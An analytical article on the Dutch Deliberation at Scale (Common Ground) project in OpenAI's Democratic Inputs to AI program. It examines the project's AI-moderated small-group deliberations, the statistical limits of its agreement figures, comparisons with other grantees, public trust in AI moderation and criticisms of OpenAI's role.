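# What Jorim Theuns's Deliberation at Scale Project Found for OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI Program

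## The project, its grant and how a session worked

Deliberation at Scale was a 2023 project to build and test a web application in which small groups discuss AI policy by video with an AI moderator. OpenAI funded it through a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI. Dembrane, a start-up in Eindhoven, led the mostly Dutch consortium that carried out the project, and its co-founder Jorim Theuns presented the work to OpenAI and to other researchers. By the third and last test, in autumn 2023, the application had been renamed Common Ground.

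### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI opened the program on 25 May 2023. In its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI noted that the law limits how an AI system may behave but leaves many choices open, such as whether an assistant should criticise public figures, how it should present disputed views, and whether its default persona should match the median person in the world, in the user's country, or in the user's demographic group. OpenAI wrote that no single individual, company or country should dictate the answers. It wanted a broadly representative group of people to exchange opinions, deliberate, and decide by a transparent procedure.

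OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000. Each team had to build a working prototype, engage at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. Selection was due on 14 July, which left fourteen weeks for the work. Teams could write their own policy question or pick one from OpenAI's list, such as how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes or when it may give medical or legal advice. The outcomes would not be binding, at least for the time being, and OpenAI stated that the specific answers mattered less than advances in the process.

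Several of OpenAI's review criteria were directly relevant to what the Dutch team later built. OpenAI favoured processes that could run online and grow, though it acknowledged that these might lose some of the benefits of face-to-face discussion. It asked for moderation that could distinguish valuable contributions from off-topic ones without letting a moderator's biases steer the group. It also encouraged teams to measure their results, using measures such as participant satisfaction and shifts in polarisation.

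Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's later review, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), though a news article on the project, Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?*, gives the number as 860. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams. According to OpenAI, far more than ten qualified, and the committee selected for a range of backgrounds and approaches.

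### Deliberation and the price of a facilitator

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen to others and may change their minds before reaching a joint judgement. OpenAI's call used a version of this idea, in which deliberation could succeed by producing either more consensus or a deeper understanding of why others disagree. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, sets more demanding conditions. Participants need the relevant facts, should have a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, and should aim at the common good instead of strategic advantage. The outcome must also be traceable to the discussion.

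The Carnegie Endowment notes that small forums such as citizens' juries can come close to this. But they reach few people, and the referendums and online consultations that reach more are shallow. Theuns later co-wrote a paper on the same difficulty, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), which counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes worldwide and describes them as resource-intensive, slow and hard to scale.

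Facilitators are one reason. Jigsaw's *Facilitation in the AI Era* defines them as people who help lead structured group conversations to successful outcomes. In a small group, much of the work is modest. An article on WiredGov, a British government news service, describes a trained facilitator prompting a conversation that might otherwise dry up and making sure that quieter people have their say. But the work does not get cheaper as a process grows, because every group needs its own facilitator. If 450 people talked in groups of three at the same time, they would need 150 facilitators. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who advised OpenAI's program, told Democracy Technologies that hiring humans to do all of that at scale would cost too much and that virtual facilitators could take their place.

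Automated moderators already existed. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Online Deliberation Platform* is a video service for small groups, with an automated moderator that runs a speaking queue and a timed agenda. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), a survey of such tools, also describes an agenda that sets out positions with the arguments for and against them, and a timer that limits each turn. Queues and timers don't depend on what participants say. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can at least respond to the content, and Deliberation at Scale set out to try using one as a moderator.

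### The consortium

Evelien Nieuwenburg and Theuns founded Dembrane. Participedia's *Dembrane* (2024), a profile whose first version came from a user named "jorim", describes it as a for-profit company with a social purpose, founded in 2023, and credits it with bringing the consortium together. Municipalities had earlier used its platform to digitise the post-it notes from workshops and link them to existing projects, Innovation Origins reported when the grant was awarded. Innovation Origins' *At Dembrane, they turn a mountain of post-its into action* reports that an investment from the fund Round One had allowed Theuns to give up another job and work on the company.

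OpenAI's public repository of the ten teams' code (OpenAI, 2023) names twelve members of the Deliberation at Scale team. Most of their affiliations are given in the speaker list for OpenAI's Demo Day, a September 2023 event at which the teams showed their work. It lists Theuns as Dembrane's founder and systems lead and Nieuwenburg as co-founder. Pepijn Verburg and Lei Nelissen were technologists at BMD Studio. Brett Hennig was a co-founder and director of the Sortition Foundation, which is named after the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot. Ran Haase, a lawyer and policy adviser, had ties to the municipality of Eindhoven and to the association of Dutch municipalities. Other members came from research, open data and online collaboration, and one, Bram Delisse, was a master's student. Neither list shows how the members divided the work. Innovation Origins also names Eindhoven University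 of Technology and an organisation called CommunitySense as supporters.

### The Demo Day talk

In the transcript of OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), Theuns introduced the team as a very large consortium, mostly in the Netherlands, that was trying to make deliberation possible at a very large scale. The process had to remain open-ended, iterative and conversational, and above all it had to empower participants. These aims set the project apart from surveys, where organisers fix the questions and answers beforehand, and from the work of several other grantees. Some of those teams worked on social choice, the mathematics of combining many preferences into one result, which Theuns admitted to having no idea how to do.

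The published transcript omits most of what followed, but an attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), cover some of it. According to the notes, joining a deliberation should be "as simple as saying hello". Participants then go through a funnel of four stages: safe, informed, deliberation, consensus. The order implies that people need to feel safe before they will take in information, and need information before they can usefully deliberate. The attendee then mentions finding "that's right", presumably the moment when someone hears a view put in a form they can accept, and a step called mapping, but doesn't explain it.

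Two entries in the notes show how unfinished the design was. The team was still exploring, with some disagreement, whether to give participants information material at all, and how to deal with polarised issues on which consensus is hard to reach was still an open problem. The indecision about information material is awkward because the funnel puts "informed" before "deliberation", and relevant information is also the first of the Carnegie Endowment's conditions. Without shared material, participants can still exchange opinions, but their agreement may rest on whatever they happened to know when they logged in.

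### A session, step by step

Participants signed in to the web application, which matched them with others. Theuns described both steps at Demo Day as features of the "first iteration". Matched participants then joined a video call, which OpenAI's summary of the project describes as a small group conversation facilitated by AI. None of the accounts of the 2023 tests gives the group size or explains how people were matched. At a later public event in Eindhoven, on 22 February 2024, the application put people into changing groups of three. More than 50 participants held 60 conversations there, about 20 hours of talk in all, according to IO+'s *Eindhoven pioneers with AI-driven city consultation*, which an AI reporter wrote from Dembrane's own event report. That is an average of about 20 minutes per conversation and three or four conversations per person. The 2023 sessions may have run the same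 way, but the Eindhoven figures do not establish that.

Once the group was together, the AI moderator took over. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), gives the clearest description of its role, citing a 2023 report by Dembrane. Common Ground used language models to "seed and moderate" live discussion and to keep it on topic. Seeding a discussion means giving people a starting point, such as an opening question or a claim to react to. Lazar and Manuali do not describe the moderator's wording, whether it spoke aloud or wrote on the screen, what prompted it to step in, or what it did when one person dominated. Those details matter for judging the design, since a moderator that posts a question every few minutes is much simpler than one that notices who has been silent.

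The discussion then had to produce statements, short claims on which participants could give an opinion. In a LinkedIn post reproduced by Innovation Origins, consortium member CeesJan Mol reported after the final test that participants had made most of the statements themselves. The rest must have come from the organisers or the software, which fits the idea of seeding. It is less clear how spoken remarks became written statements. The application may have transcribed the calls and drafted statements from the transcript, or people may have typed them. One participant in the final test worried that others could not "see my answers", which suggests that at least some text appeared on screen. OpenAI lists voice-to-text transcription among the ten projects' uses of AI but does not attribute it to this team.

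Dembrane also had a tool, separate from Common Ground, that worked from recordings. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes how organisers put audio files of conversations in a shared folder, and Dembrane transcribed them, split the transcripts into small parts and analysed these with language models. The tool processed conversations after they had ended and had no moderator. It shows that the company could turn speech into text, but not that Common Ground did so during a call.

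Participants then voted, with each vote recording one person's opinion on one statement. Mol's account does not list the voting options, so people may or may not have been able to pass or register doubt as well as agree and disagree. The format resembles Polis, an online platform where users post short statements and anonymously mark their support for other people's. OpenAI's call had named Polis as an inspiration. Common Ground added a live conversation around the voting, which is why the process counts as deliberation and why it needed a moderator.

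The sessions produced statements with votes attached, and the team selected those it could confidently say participants agreed on (226 in the final test). Nothing in the public accounts indicates that the AI moderator wrote a group's conclusions or decided what counted as agreement.

### The three tests

Mol called the October session the "third and final test", and little is on record about the first two. The Demo Day notes suggest that the team had run at least one online trial by late September and was still planning an offline one. OpenAI had asked every team for "run reports", structured accounts of each pilot. Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the program, told the Demo Day audience that these were unpolished technical documents kept in a shared online hub. The press coverage and OpenAI's summaries don't give dates or sizes for the first two tests or describe what the team changed between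 them. The only certain change is to the name. The team presented itself as Deliberation at Scale in September, and Mol wrote in October that the application was "now called Common Ground".

The final test, which is better documented, had 449 participants and took place on a Thursday evening. IO+'s *Common Ground* (2023), a version of the same news article dated 3 November, links to Mol's post, whose ID encodes the date 21 October 2023, a Saturday. The test therefore most likely took place on 19 October, one day before OpenAI's deadline for the public report. If so, the team had almost no time to analyse its largest known data set before the report was due. The grant required 500 participants, 51 more than this session had, so whether the project met that minimum depends on how many other people joined the first two tests.

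## Agreement and participants' experience in the final test

Almost everything on record about the results of the final test comes from a LinkedIn post by CeesJan Mol that Innovation Origins quoted. Mol wrote that the 449 participants had expressed 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, and that the team found 226 statements on which it could "confidently say that people agreed". He thought the application had worked and that people had managed to agree among themselves. Mol also quoted an email in which OpenAI said it was impressed by what the team had built and asked how the team would like to continue the collaboration. In the quoted lines, OpenAI praised the team's ideas but did not discuss the results.

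On average, each participant cast about 15 votes and each statement received about 11. Participants agreed on 38% of statements. The votes cast were about 2.5% of the roughly 270,000 possible if all 449 people had voted on all 602 statements. Such thin coverage is normal for this format, since nobody can read 600 statements in an evening, but it means the verdict on a typical statement rests on very few people.

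Mol did not say how the team decided that people agreed. "Confidently" suggests a minimum share of votes or a statistical test, but it could also describe the organisers' judgement. The statements people "agreed" on could include some they agreed were wrong. Some of the other 376 statements may have divided people, and others may have received too few votes to tell. Mol also did not say how the team recruited participants, and neither the post nor the article around it gives an example of a statement.

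### What 11 votes can establish

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing rule for counting agreement matters. Suppose that every statement received exactly 11 votes and that the team counted a statement as agreed if at least 9 votes were in favour. Nothing suggests that the team used this rule.

Nine votes out of 11 is 82% support. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the plausible range of support among a large pool of similar people, runs from about 52% to 95%. A statement that just passes therefore probably has majority support in that pool, but the vote doesn't show whether the majority is slim or nearly unanimous.

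Some statements would also pass by luck. If people were evenly split on a statement, at least 9 of 11 voters would still favour it about 3% of the time. Across 602 such statements, that makes about 20 false agreements, or about 39 if the team also counted statements that people jointly rejected. Chance alone cannot explain 226. A mild general tendency to say yes comes much closer. If people agreed with any statement 70% of the time, whatever its content, about 31% of statements, or 188, would pass. If they agreed a little over 72% of the time, the expected number would be 226.

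A very different set of opinions would give the same total. If 235 of the statements had 90% support and people were evenly split on the other 367, the rule would pass about 214 of the popular statements and 12 of the divisive ones, or 226 in all. The process would then have separated real common ground fairly well from the rest, whereas in the first case it would have identified nothing, because every statement was equally popular and passed or failed by chance. The published total can't distinguish these cases, but the votes on each statement would help, since uniform support would produce a single cluster of results and the mixed case would produce two.

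This picture is too favorable because it relies on two simplifications. The first is treating the average of 11 votes per statement as if every statement received that many. If 50 opening statements had received 100 votes each, the other 552 would have shared 1,835 votes, or about three each. Even if all three voters agreed with a statement, true support for it could still be below half.

The second is that the calculation treats each vote as independent, but the voters had been talking to each other. People in the same group heard the same arguments, and may have followed whoever spoke first or most confidently. In the extreme case, the 11 voters on a statement would come from three groups of three and one pair, and each group would vote as a bloc. A statement that evenly split the public would then pass the 9-of-11 rule 12.5% of the time instead of 3%, so about 75 statements would pass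 by chance instead of 20. Deliberation is supposed to let people influence one another, but 11 votes from four conversations are weaker evidence of what the wider public thinks than 11 votes from strangers.

### How two other teams measured agreement

Two other teams in OpenAI's program published agreement figures and the rules they used to calculate them. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on a project by the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. Participants voted on statements on Polis, and the team defined firm consensus as at least 70% agreement. Of 389 statements about priorities for governing AI, 307 (79%) reached that level, and 171 reached 90% agreement.

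That is about twice Common Ground's 38%, but the project's other results show why the two shares can't be ranked. When a youth group discussed regional and cultural variation in AI, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. In Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements did, on how AI should handle conflicts between human rights and local law or culture. With the same threshold throughout, the share ranged from 4% to 79% depending on the question and the participants. Devine and colleagues concluded that broad consensus may break down over narrower decisions. Whether Common Ground's 38% is a good result therefore depends partly on how hard its question was. The participants matter too. About half of *Recursive Public*'s international group worked in or around AI, and the team had found them through newsletters, social media and professional contacts.

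*Recursive Public* had far more votes on at least some of its statements. One statement, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect the country's religious traditions in their answers, drew 144 votes in favour and 106 against. With 250 votes, the Wilson interval for the share in favour is about 51% to 64%, less than a third as wide as the interval for 9 out of 11.

The Collective Dialogues team instead measured how many people supported a finished policy. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) first had 200 to 300 Americans, chosen to match the census, learn about an issue, write responses and vote on those of others. GPT-4 turned the responses with the broadest support across demographic groups into policy clauses, which experts and a second public panel helped to revise. About 1,000 people then voted on the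 result. The team did this three times, for medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Overall support for the three policies ranged from 75% to 81%, and the lowest support in any demographic group ranged from 70% to 75%.

Votes were sparse in the early stages here as well. Each run produced around 5,000 responses and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per response, and the software estimated the missing votes from the ones cast. The final vote largely makes up for this, since a sample of 1,000 keeps the sampling error under three percentage points either way. Mol doesn't mention a final vote like this. Voting on a shortlist of 20 statements would have taken each of the 449 participants little more effort than the 15 votes they had already cast, and would have given each statement about 40 times the average number of votes.

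According to OpenAI's transcript of its Demo Day, the team's presenter said it was unclear whether the broad support (75–81%) came from the process or from a topic that wasn't very contentious. Later results partly resolve this uncertainty. According to OpenAI, all the guidelines, including those on vaccines, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

### What the agreements were worth

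A team can raise its number of agreements by collecting blander statements. OpenAI reports average support of 85% for a clause in the Collective Dialogues that said the policy should be expanded and updated regularly as new issues arise. The clause is sensible, but it doesn't help a model respond to a user who asks whether to vaccinate a child. A developer could learn far more about what to build from the *Recursive Public* statement about religious countries, which split people 144 to 106. Common Ground's 226 statements are of little use as rules for a model if most resemble the Collective Dialogues clause, but the evening was productive if even 20 resemble the *Recursive Public* statement.

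People can also agree with statements that conflict. *Recursive Public* used the language model Claude to sort submissions on its human-rights question into themes. The theme that AI should follow universal principles received 281 votes in favour and 86 against, and the theme that it should adapt to local context received 255 in favour and 104 against. These totals combine votes on many separate statements, so the same people may not have endorsed both positions. But both won more than 70% of their votes, so the tally would give a developer little help in choosing between them.

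A vote also doesn't record the voter's reason or how strongly they hold the view. Manuel Wüthrich, of the Generative Social Choice team, made the related point at Demo Day that when people can only approve or not approve, the wording of the question sets the threshold for approval. Common Ground was well placed to capture reasons because its participants were talking to each other, but there is no record of whether it attached those reasons to the statements. A list of 226 statements without reasons would not meet the Carnegie Endowment's condition that outcomes be traceable to the discussion.

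OpenAI says that every Collective Dialogues session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and that majority voting produced outcomes these people strongly opposed. Under the 9-of-11 rule, a statement could count as an agreement even if two participants strongly objected to it. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that AI could point out where an emerging consensus has not dealt with a strong objection, but there is no sign that Common Ground did this.

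Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, go further and question whether participation should aim for abstract principles or consensus at all. They interviewed representatives of half the grant teams and spoke to the Common Ground team twice. They describe most of the projects as variations on Polis, probably because OpenAI's call had steered them that way. The Common Ground team seems to have shared some of these doubts. In its final report, as quoted by Moats and Ganguly, the team expects different situations to need different tools and repeats a commentator's remark that "Socio-cultural specificity, not generalisability, might be a strength". If the team believes this, the number of statements participants agreed on is a poor measure of its success.

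Lazar and Manuali class Common Ground among the projects that used language models to facilitate discussion, separately from those that used them to write statements with wide appeal. Participants made most of the statements, so the 226 agreements probably reflect positions that somebody in the room held. This counts in their favour, because it is less certain when a model drafts a compromise.

The Innovation Origins article lists "key findings" from the team's final report. Participants reportedly wanted public input into AI policy, more transparency, testing for bias, better public education and more collaboration between companies, governments and others. The list contains no figures. According to the article, "most participants" considered public input essential and this held across demographics, but it gives no percentage and names no group. People who join a Thursday evening discussion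 of AI policy with strangers are also likely to think that public input matters. The article doesn't connect any of the findings to the 226 statements, so they are best read as themes that came up.

### Two complaints

Mol acknowledged that not everything went well and quoted two participants. One reported that "some of the participants left the group in the middle of the discussion". The other could not tell whether the rest of the group saw their answers, because "no one responded to me". Mol did not say how many of the 449 participants had similar trouble, so it is unclear how common these problems were.

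Departures are especially damaging in a group of three, because one leaves only two people talking and a second ends the conversation. People who find a discussion boring, hostile or hopeless are probably more likely to leave than those who enjoy talking with like-minded people, so the votes of those who stay may overstate agreement. It is unclear whether the 449 participants include everyone who logged in or only those who finished. If a quarter had left before voting, the rest would have cast about 20 votes each instead of 15.

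The second complaint may have arisen because the screen didn't show that an answer had reached the others, which a designer could fix quickly. Or the others may have seen the answer and ignored it. That would be more serious, because someone whom nobody answers is not being heard on the roughly equal terms that the Carnegie Endowment requires. A human facilitator would normally notice an unanswered contribution and invite someone to respond. The AI moderator either didn't do this or did it in a way the participant missed. The vote totals wouldn't reveal the problem, since this participant may still have cast 15 votes like everyone else.

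### Did the conversations build opinions?

Mol concluded from the vote counts that engaging with others on Common Ground "promotes opinion-building", probably a translation of the Dutch *meningsvorming*, the forming of opinions. This is clearly true in the weak sense that people read statements and took positions on them. The vote counts can't support the stronger claim that talking to each other changed or improved what people thought, because they record only people's final positions.

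*Recursive Public* gives a reason to doubt that the conversations produced the agreement. Its participants agreed on 79% of the agenda statements by reading and voting on Polis, without any live conversation built into the voting. People can already agree on a lot before they talk, and their votes will reflect that. To show that the conversations produced agreement, the Deliberation at Scale team would have needed to ask people for their views before and after the conversations, and ideally to have a second group vote on the same statements without talking.

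Other projects have done at least part of this. Deliberations.US, which *Conversation Networks* (2025) describes, shows participants short videos on topics such as the electoral college, places them in small video groups and measures their attitudes before and after. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports a study of 5,734 participants, in which people often updated their views after deliberating and converged on a shared position. The AI in that study wrote and revised group statements but did not moderate a live call, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to Common Ground, though it makes Mol's claim more plausible. The only change of mind that OpenAI later credited to the Dutch team's sessions was in participants' confidence in the public's ability to help guide AI, not in their opinions on any of the 602 statements.

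## Trust in AI and the project's place in OpenAI's January 2024 lessons

OpenAI reported this change in confidence in its summary of what the ten teams had learned, published on 16 January 2024, almost three months after the final test. OpenAI drew five lessons in the summary and named Deliberation at Scale only under the fifth.

### The five lessons

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture people's more stable values and sensitive enough, or run often enough, to detect real changes of view.

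OpenAI's second lesson was about the digital divide. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across it, and some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Language was also an obstacle. The Philippine news site Rappler, another grantee, transcribed discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon with OpenAI's Whisper and reported that some errors significantly changed the meaning of what a participant had said.

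The next two lessons were that compromise is hard when a small group holds strong views, as in the Collective Dialogues, and that reaching one outcome can conflict with representing a range of opinions. The Generative Social Choice team dealt with the second problem by highlighting a few key positions instead of one. The Inclusive.AI team found that people considered a voting method fairer and more democratic if it recorded how strongly they felt and gave everyone an equal say.

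OpenAI named three teams that looked for proposals with support across polarised groups, and Deliberation at Scale was not one of them. OpenAI did not visibly draw on the 226 agreements from the project's final test in its lessons about agreement. It did not explain why, but Mol's count would have been hard to use there because it doesn't show whether people from opposing groups agreed.

In its fifth lesson, on hopes and anxieties about the future of AI governance, OpenAI credits the Dutch team with two findings. The team shares the finding about caution towards AI with Recursive Public and the finding about confidence in the public with Collective Dialogues.

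### Caution about whom, or what?

OpenAI attributes the caution to "collaborations with a municipal government and roundtables with various stakeholders". The people involved were interested in using AI to improve democratic processes but wary about how much power or influence democratic institutions should give AI systems and their developers.

OpenAI names neither the municipality nor the stakeholders, and doesn't say which team did what. Eindhoven is a plausible guess for the municipality, because consortium member Ran Haase had ties to it. According to the transcript of OpenAI's Demo Day, participants in Recursive Public's face-to-face consultation in Taiwan included Indigenous people, new immigrants and public agencies that deal with AI. The finding seems to come from meetings with officials and stakeholders, not from the 449 people in the final test. Because it comes without the number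 of participants or the question they answered, it is best treated as an impression that two teams shared.

The finding also combines worries about using AI with worries about relying on its developer. A city official might accept a language model summarising a public consultation but not want the city to depend on an American company. Another might trust the company but want a person to write the summary. In a process like Common Ground, people can trust or distrust at least four things: the AI moderator, the use of AI by democratic institutions, the developer, and their fellow citizens. OpenAI's two findings cover all of these except the AI moderator.

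Most of what is known about trust in the moderator comes from Moats and Ganguly. Members of the Common Ground team told them that the chatbot facilitators could be "clunky at times", but that participants mostly seemed to enjoy the process and said they had learned from it. Enjoyment is weak evidence of trust, since people can enjoy meeting two or three strangers while ignoring the software. Moats and Ganguly also report, as Mol does not, that the participants came from a representative sample and that the team randomly assigned them to groups of three or four.

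Rappler compared AI and human moderators more directly. It prompted ChatGPT to act as "Rai", the moderator of an online chat room, and also ran discussions with human moderators. It held more than a dozen consultations between September and November 2023, and participants found the human-moderated ones more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. Some of the discussions took place in person, so the setting may explain part of the difference. Inclusive.AI, which also used a chatbot to moderate, found that satisfaction differed between participants who had trusted AI beforehand and those who had not. Moats and Ganguly suggest that sceptics may need human moderators.

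People's caution about AI in democratic institutions probably depends on the job they imagine it doing. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveyed 1,040 people around the world, distinguishes AI that takes over part of a decision or represents people in deliberation from AI that explains, translates and summarises while people decide. Common Ground was closer to the second kind because participants cast the votes themselves, though it also let software influence the discussion. OpenAI does not say whether the people at the roundtables were thinking of a moderator, a summarising tool or something with far more authority.

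### The German experiment

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) measured a related kind of caution in a much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*. They surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. They described 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and detecting disruption. Each respondent read six randomly chosen descriptions, three with AI doing the task and three with a human. Because the assignment to AI or a human was random, differences in the answers can be attributed to the mention of AI.

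After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and, on five statements, the quality of the process, including whether it ensured a fair discussion and whether they trusted it. Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and rated quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty".

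The penalty is statistically well established but modest. Answers about interest had a standard deviation of 1.98 points, so the drop was about 15% of a standard deviation. The drop in quality ratings was about 22% of a standard deviation. Most of the variation in people's interest was unrelated to whether AI or a human did the task.

The penalty on interest also varied widely between people. It grew by 0.13 for each point by which a respondent rated the risks of AI above the average. It shrank by 0.07 for each point above average in belief in AI's benefits, and by 0.10 for each point above average in readiness to attribute human qualities to AI. Someone one point below average on risks and one point above average on the other two would therefore show no penalty (0.30 − 0.13 − 0.07 − 0.10 = 0). General attitudes to technology made no significant difference.

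These results fit the caution that OpenAI reported, but they don't confirm it directly. Respondents judged whether they would join a discussion and how good it would be, not how much power a government should give to AI or its developers. They also only read descriptions instead of taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that experience might make people more supportive. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* is consistent with this, since its participants preferred the AI's group statements to those of human mediators.

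Still, people reading a description are in much the same position as people deciding whether to accept an invitation. If sceptics stay away, participants' satisfaction will overstate how acceptable the process is to everyone else. A representative sample may not solve this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe a new divide that doesn't follow the familiar lines of education or demographics, so a group can match the population on age, gender and education and still contain too few people who distrust AI. Such a shortage would be consistent with OpenAI's lesson that participants recruited online leaned optimistic.

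### Confidence in fellow citizens

OpenAI's claim about confidence is stronger than its claim about caution because it is causal. OpenAI says taking part "made people more likely" to think the public could help guide AI, but for the Dutch sessions it gives no survey question, number of respondents or size of change. Innovation Origins' summary of the team's final report has no before-and-after figures either.

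Konya and colleagues do give the question they used for Collective Dialogues. Before and after the first two dialogues in a run, they asked whether the public has "insights useful to guide how AI assistants answer difficult questions". The share saying yes rose every time. The researchers describe this as a simple test and "basic evidence" that deliberation changed people's views. The Dutch team may have used the same question, a similar one or several.

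Readers can't tell whether a change is larger than chance would produce without knowing the number of respondents. Suppose 50 people answered before and after, 5 switched from no to yes, and 2 switched from yes to no. The share saying yes would rise by six points. But if switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With 450 people and the same proportions, 45 would switch to yes and 18 to no, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

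People leaving early, which Mol reported in the final test, can distort the results even in a large sample. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes at the start, and 20 people then leave, 15 of whom had said no. Of the 80 who remain, 55 say yes, so support appears to rise from 60% to 69% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person's two answers would avoid this error. About 90% of the people recruited for each collective dialogue completed it, which limits the possible distortion there but doesn't remove it. If only 10 of the 100 people left and all had said no, support would still appear to rise from 60% to 67%.

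Even real changes in individual answers might have little to do with deliberation. People who have just spent an evening giving their views on AI may want to believe that such views are useful, or may guess what the organisers hope to hear. A control group, which answers the same questions at both times without taking part, would show how much answers change anyway. Stanford's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 participants in Meta's forum on AI with 1,108 controls. Smaller projects can also use control groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *National Deliberation AI Policies* reports on 202 participants across the United States and 273 controls. Konya and colleagues describe no control group for their question, and OpenAI mentions none for the Dutch sessions.

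A control group would still not show whether the conversation itself mattered. Confidence in the public also rose in the Collective Dialogues, where participants exchanged text through a platform and, as Konya and colleagues note, did not get to know one another. The rise on Common Ground may therefore not have come from meeting reasonable strangers, since learning about the issue or reading other people's answers may be enough. As with the agreements, only a comparison with people who voted alone could isolate the effect of a live call. To isolate the effect of the AI moderator, the Dutch team would also have needed groups with a human moderator.

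I find a modest version of the claim plausible: people probably left the sessions with somewhat more confidence in the public. That confidence may not have lasted, especially since one of OpenAI's own lessons was that opinions can change from day to day. It also doesn't imply more trust in AI, because a participant could be impressed by the other people in the group but not by the software.

### Trust in the developer

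Much of the criticism of the program is about OpenAI's role. In a paper that first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2025, Moats and Ganguly criticise the program's search for abstract principles and consensus. They also argue that the program assumed that participation must scale, that it should concern a single general model, that one form of participation suits everyone, and that participants should represent the whole public. They would prefer some processes to be built around particular communities and uses, with participants free to raise problems or conclude that they don't need AI at all.

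Their most serious objection is that the results were not binding. They quote Marci Harris of the civic-technology organisation POPVOX, who called such exercises "market research" when nothing is at stake. They also doubt that a process can be fully transparent when the company doesn't disclose its training data or methods, though they accept there are good reasons for some secrecy. Many people also doubt that their input affects decisions outside AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 48.7% said a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything.

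Most of the teams Moats and Ganguly spoke to were happy with the program and said OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. Many also had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan. Moats and Ganguly don't attribute these remarks to particular teams, so the Dutch team may or may not have shared them. They don't doubt the good intentions of OpenAI's staff, but they think such exercises may be tokenistic by design and may help prevent outside regulation.

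Landemore, who advised the program, similarly told Democracy Technologies that the people involved really wanted to democratise AI, but that the companies' incentives were "completely misaligned with the common good". Her example was Meta, which cut its forum from about 6,000 participants to 1,500 for the round on AI. She wants public money to pay for deliberative platforms.

Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, widen the comparison to projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask what each project was for, how its deliberation worked and what came of it, and compare the projects with the broader aims of deliberative democracy. For Deliberation at Scale, the hardest question to answer is what came of it. The project produced software, a report and a set of agreed statements, but no known decision depended on any of them.

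OpenAI's call, as quoted in Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*, described the effort as complementing rather than replacing "regulation of AI by governments". In the April 2024 talk OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, Teddy Lee, a product manager on OpenAI's new Collective Alignment team, gave fuller reasons for seeking public input: no small group can be trusted always to make the best choices for humanity, public input can increase trust, and models will work better in places whose values and languages they reflect.

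Lee was also frank about the company's interests, saying that models that fit local markets are a business opportunity and that models that behave as people want are less likely to "force the legislators to take more severe action". Critics could cite the second reason as support for their suspicion about regulation. It is also compatible with a sincere effort, since a company that did what the public wanted would give legislators less to correct. The two interpretations differ on whether public input can change something the company would otherwise have kept.

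### What the Collective Alignment team did next

In its January 2024 summary, OpenAI announced the Collective Alignment team, which was to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's models. The team was also to run pilots that brought the grant teams' prototypes into that work. In April, Lee said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into development and deployment, but he did not say which. He described Deliberation at Scale in a single sentence, as a platform for AI-enabled deliberation with a "pretty exciting approach".

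OpenAI's later published work was on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). It also said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, as a step towards much broader public input.

OpenAI published detailed results in August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, including the Netherlands, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal answer was a matter of judgement. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content,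 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. This partly answers the "market research" objection, because public input led to changes in the rules. But OpenAI chose the prompts, made the final decisions, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy.

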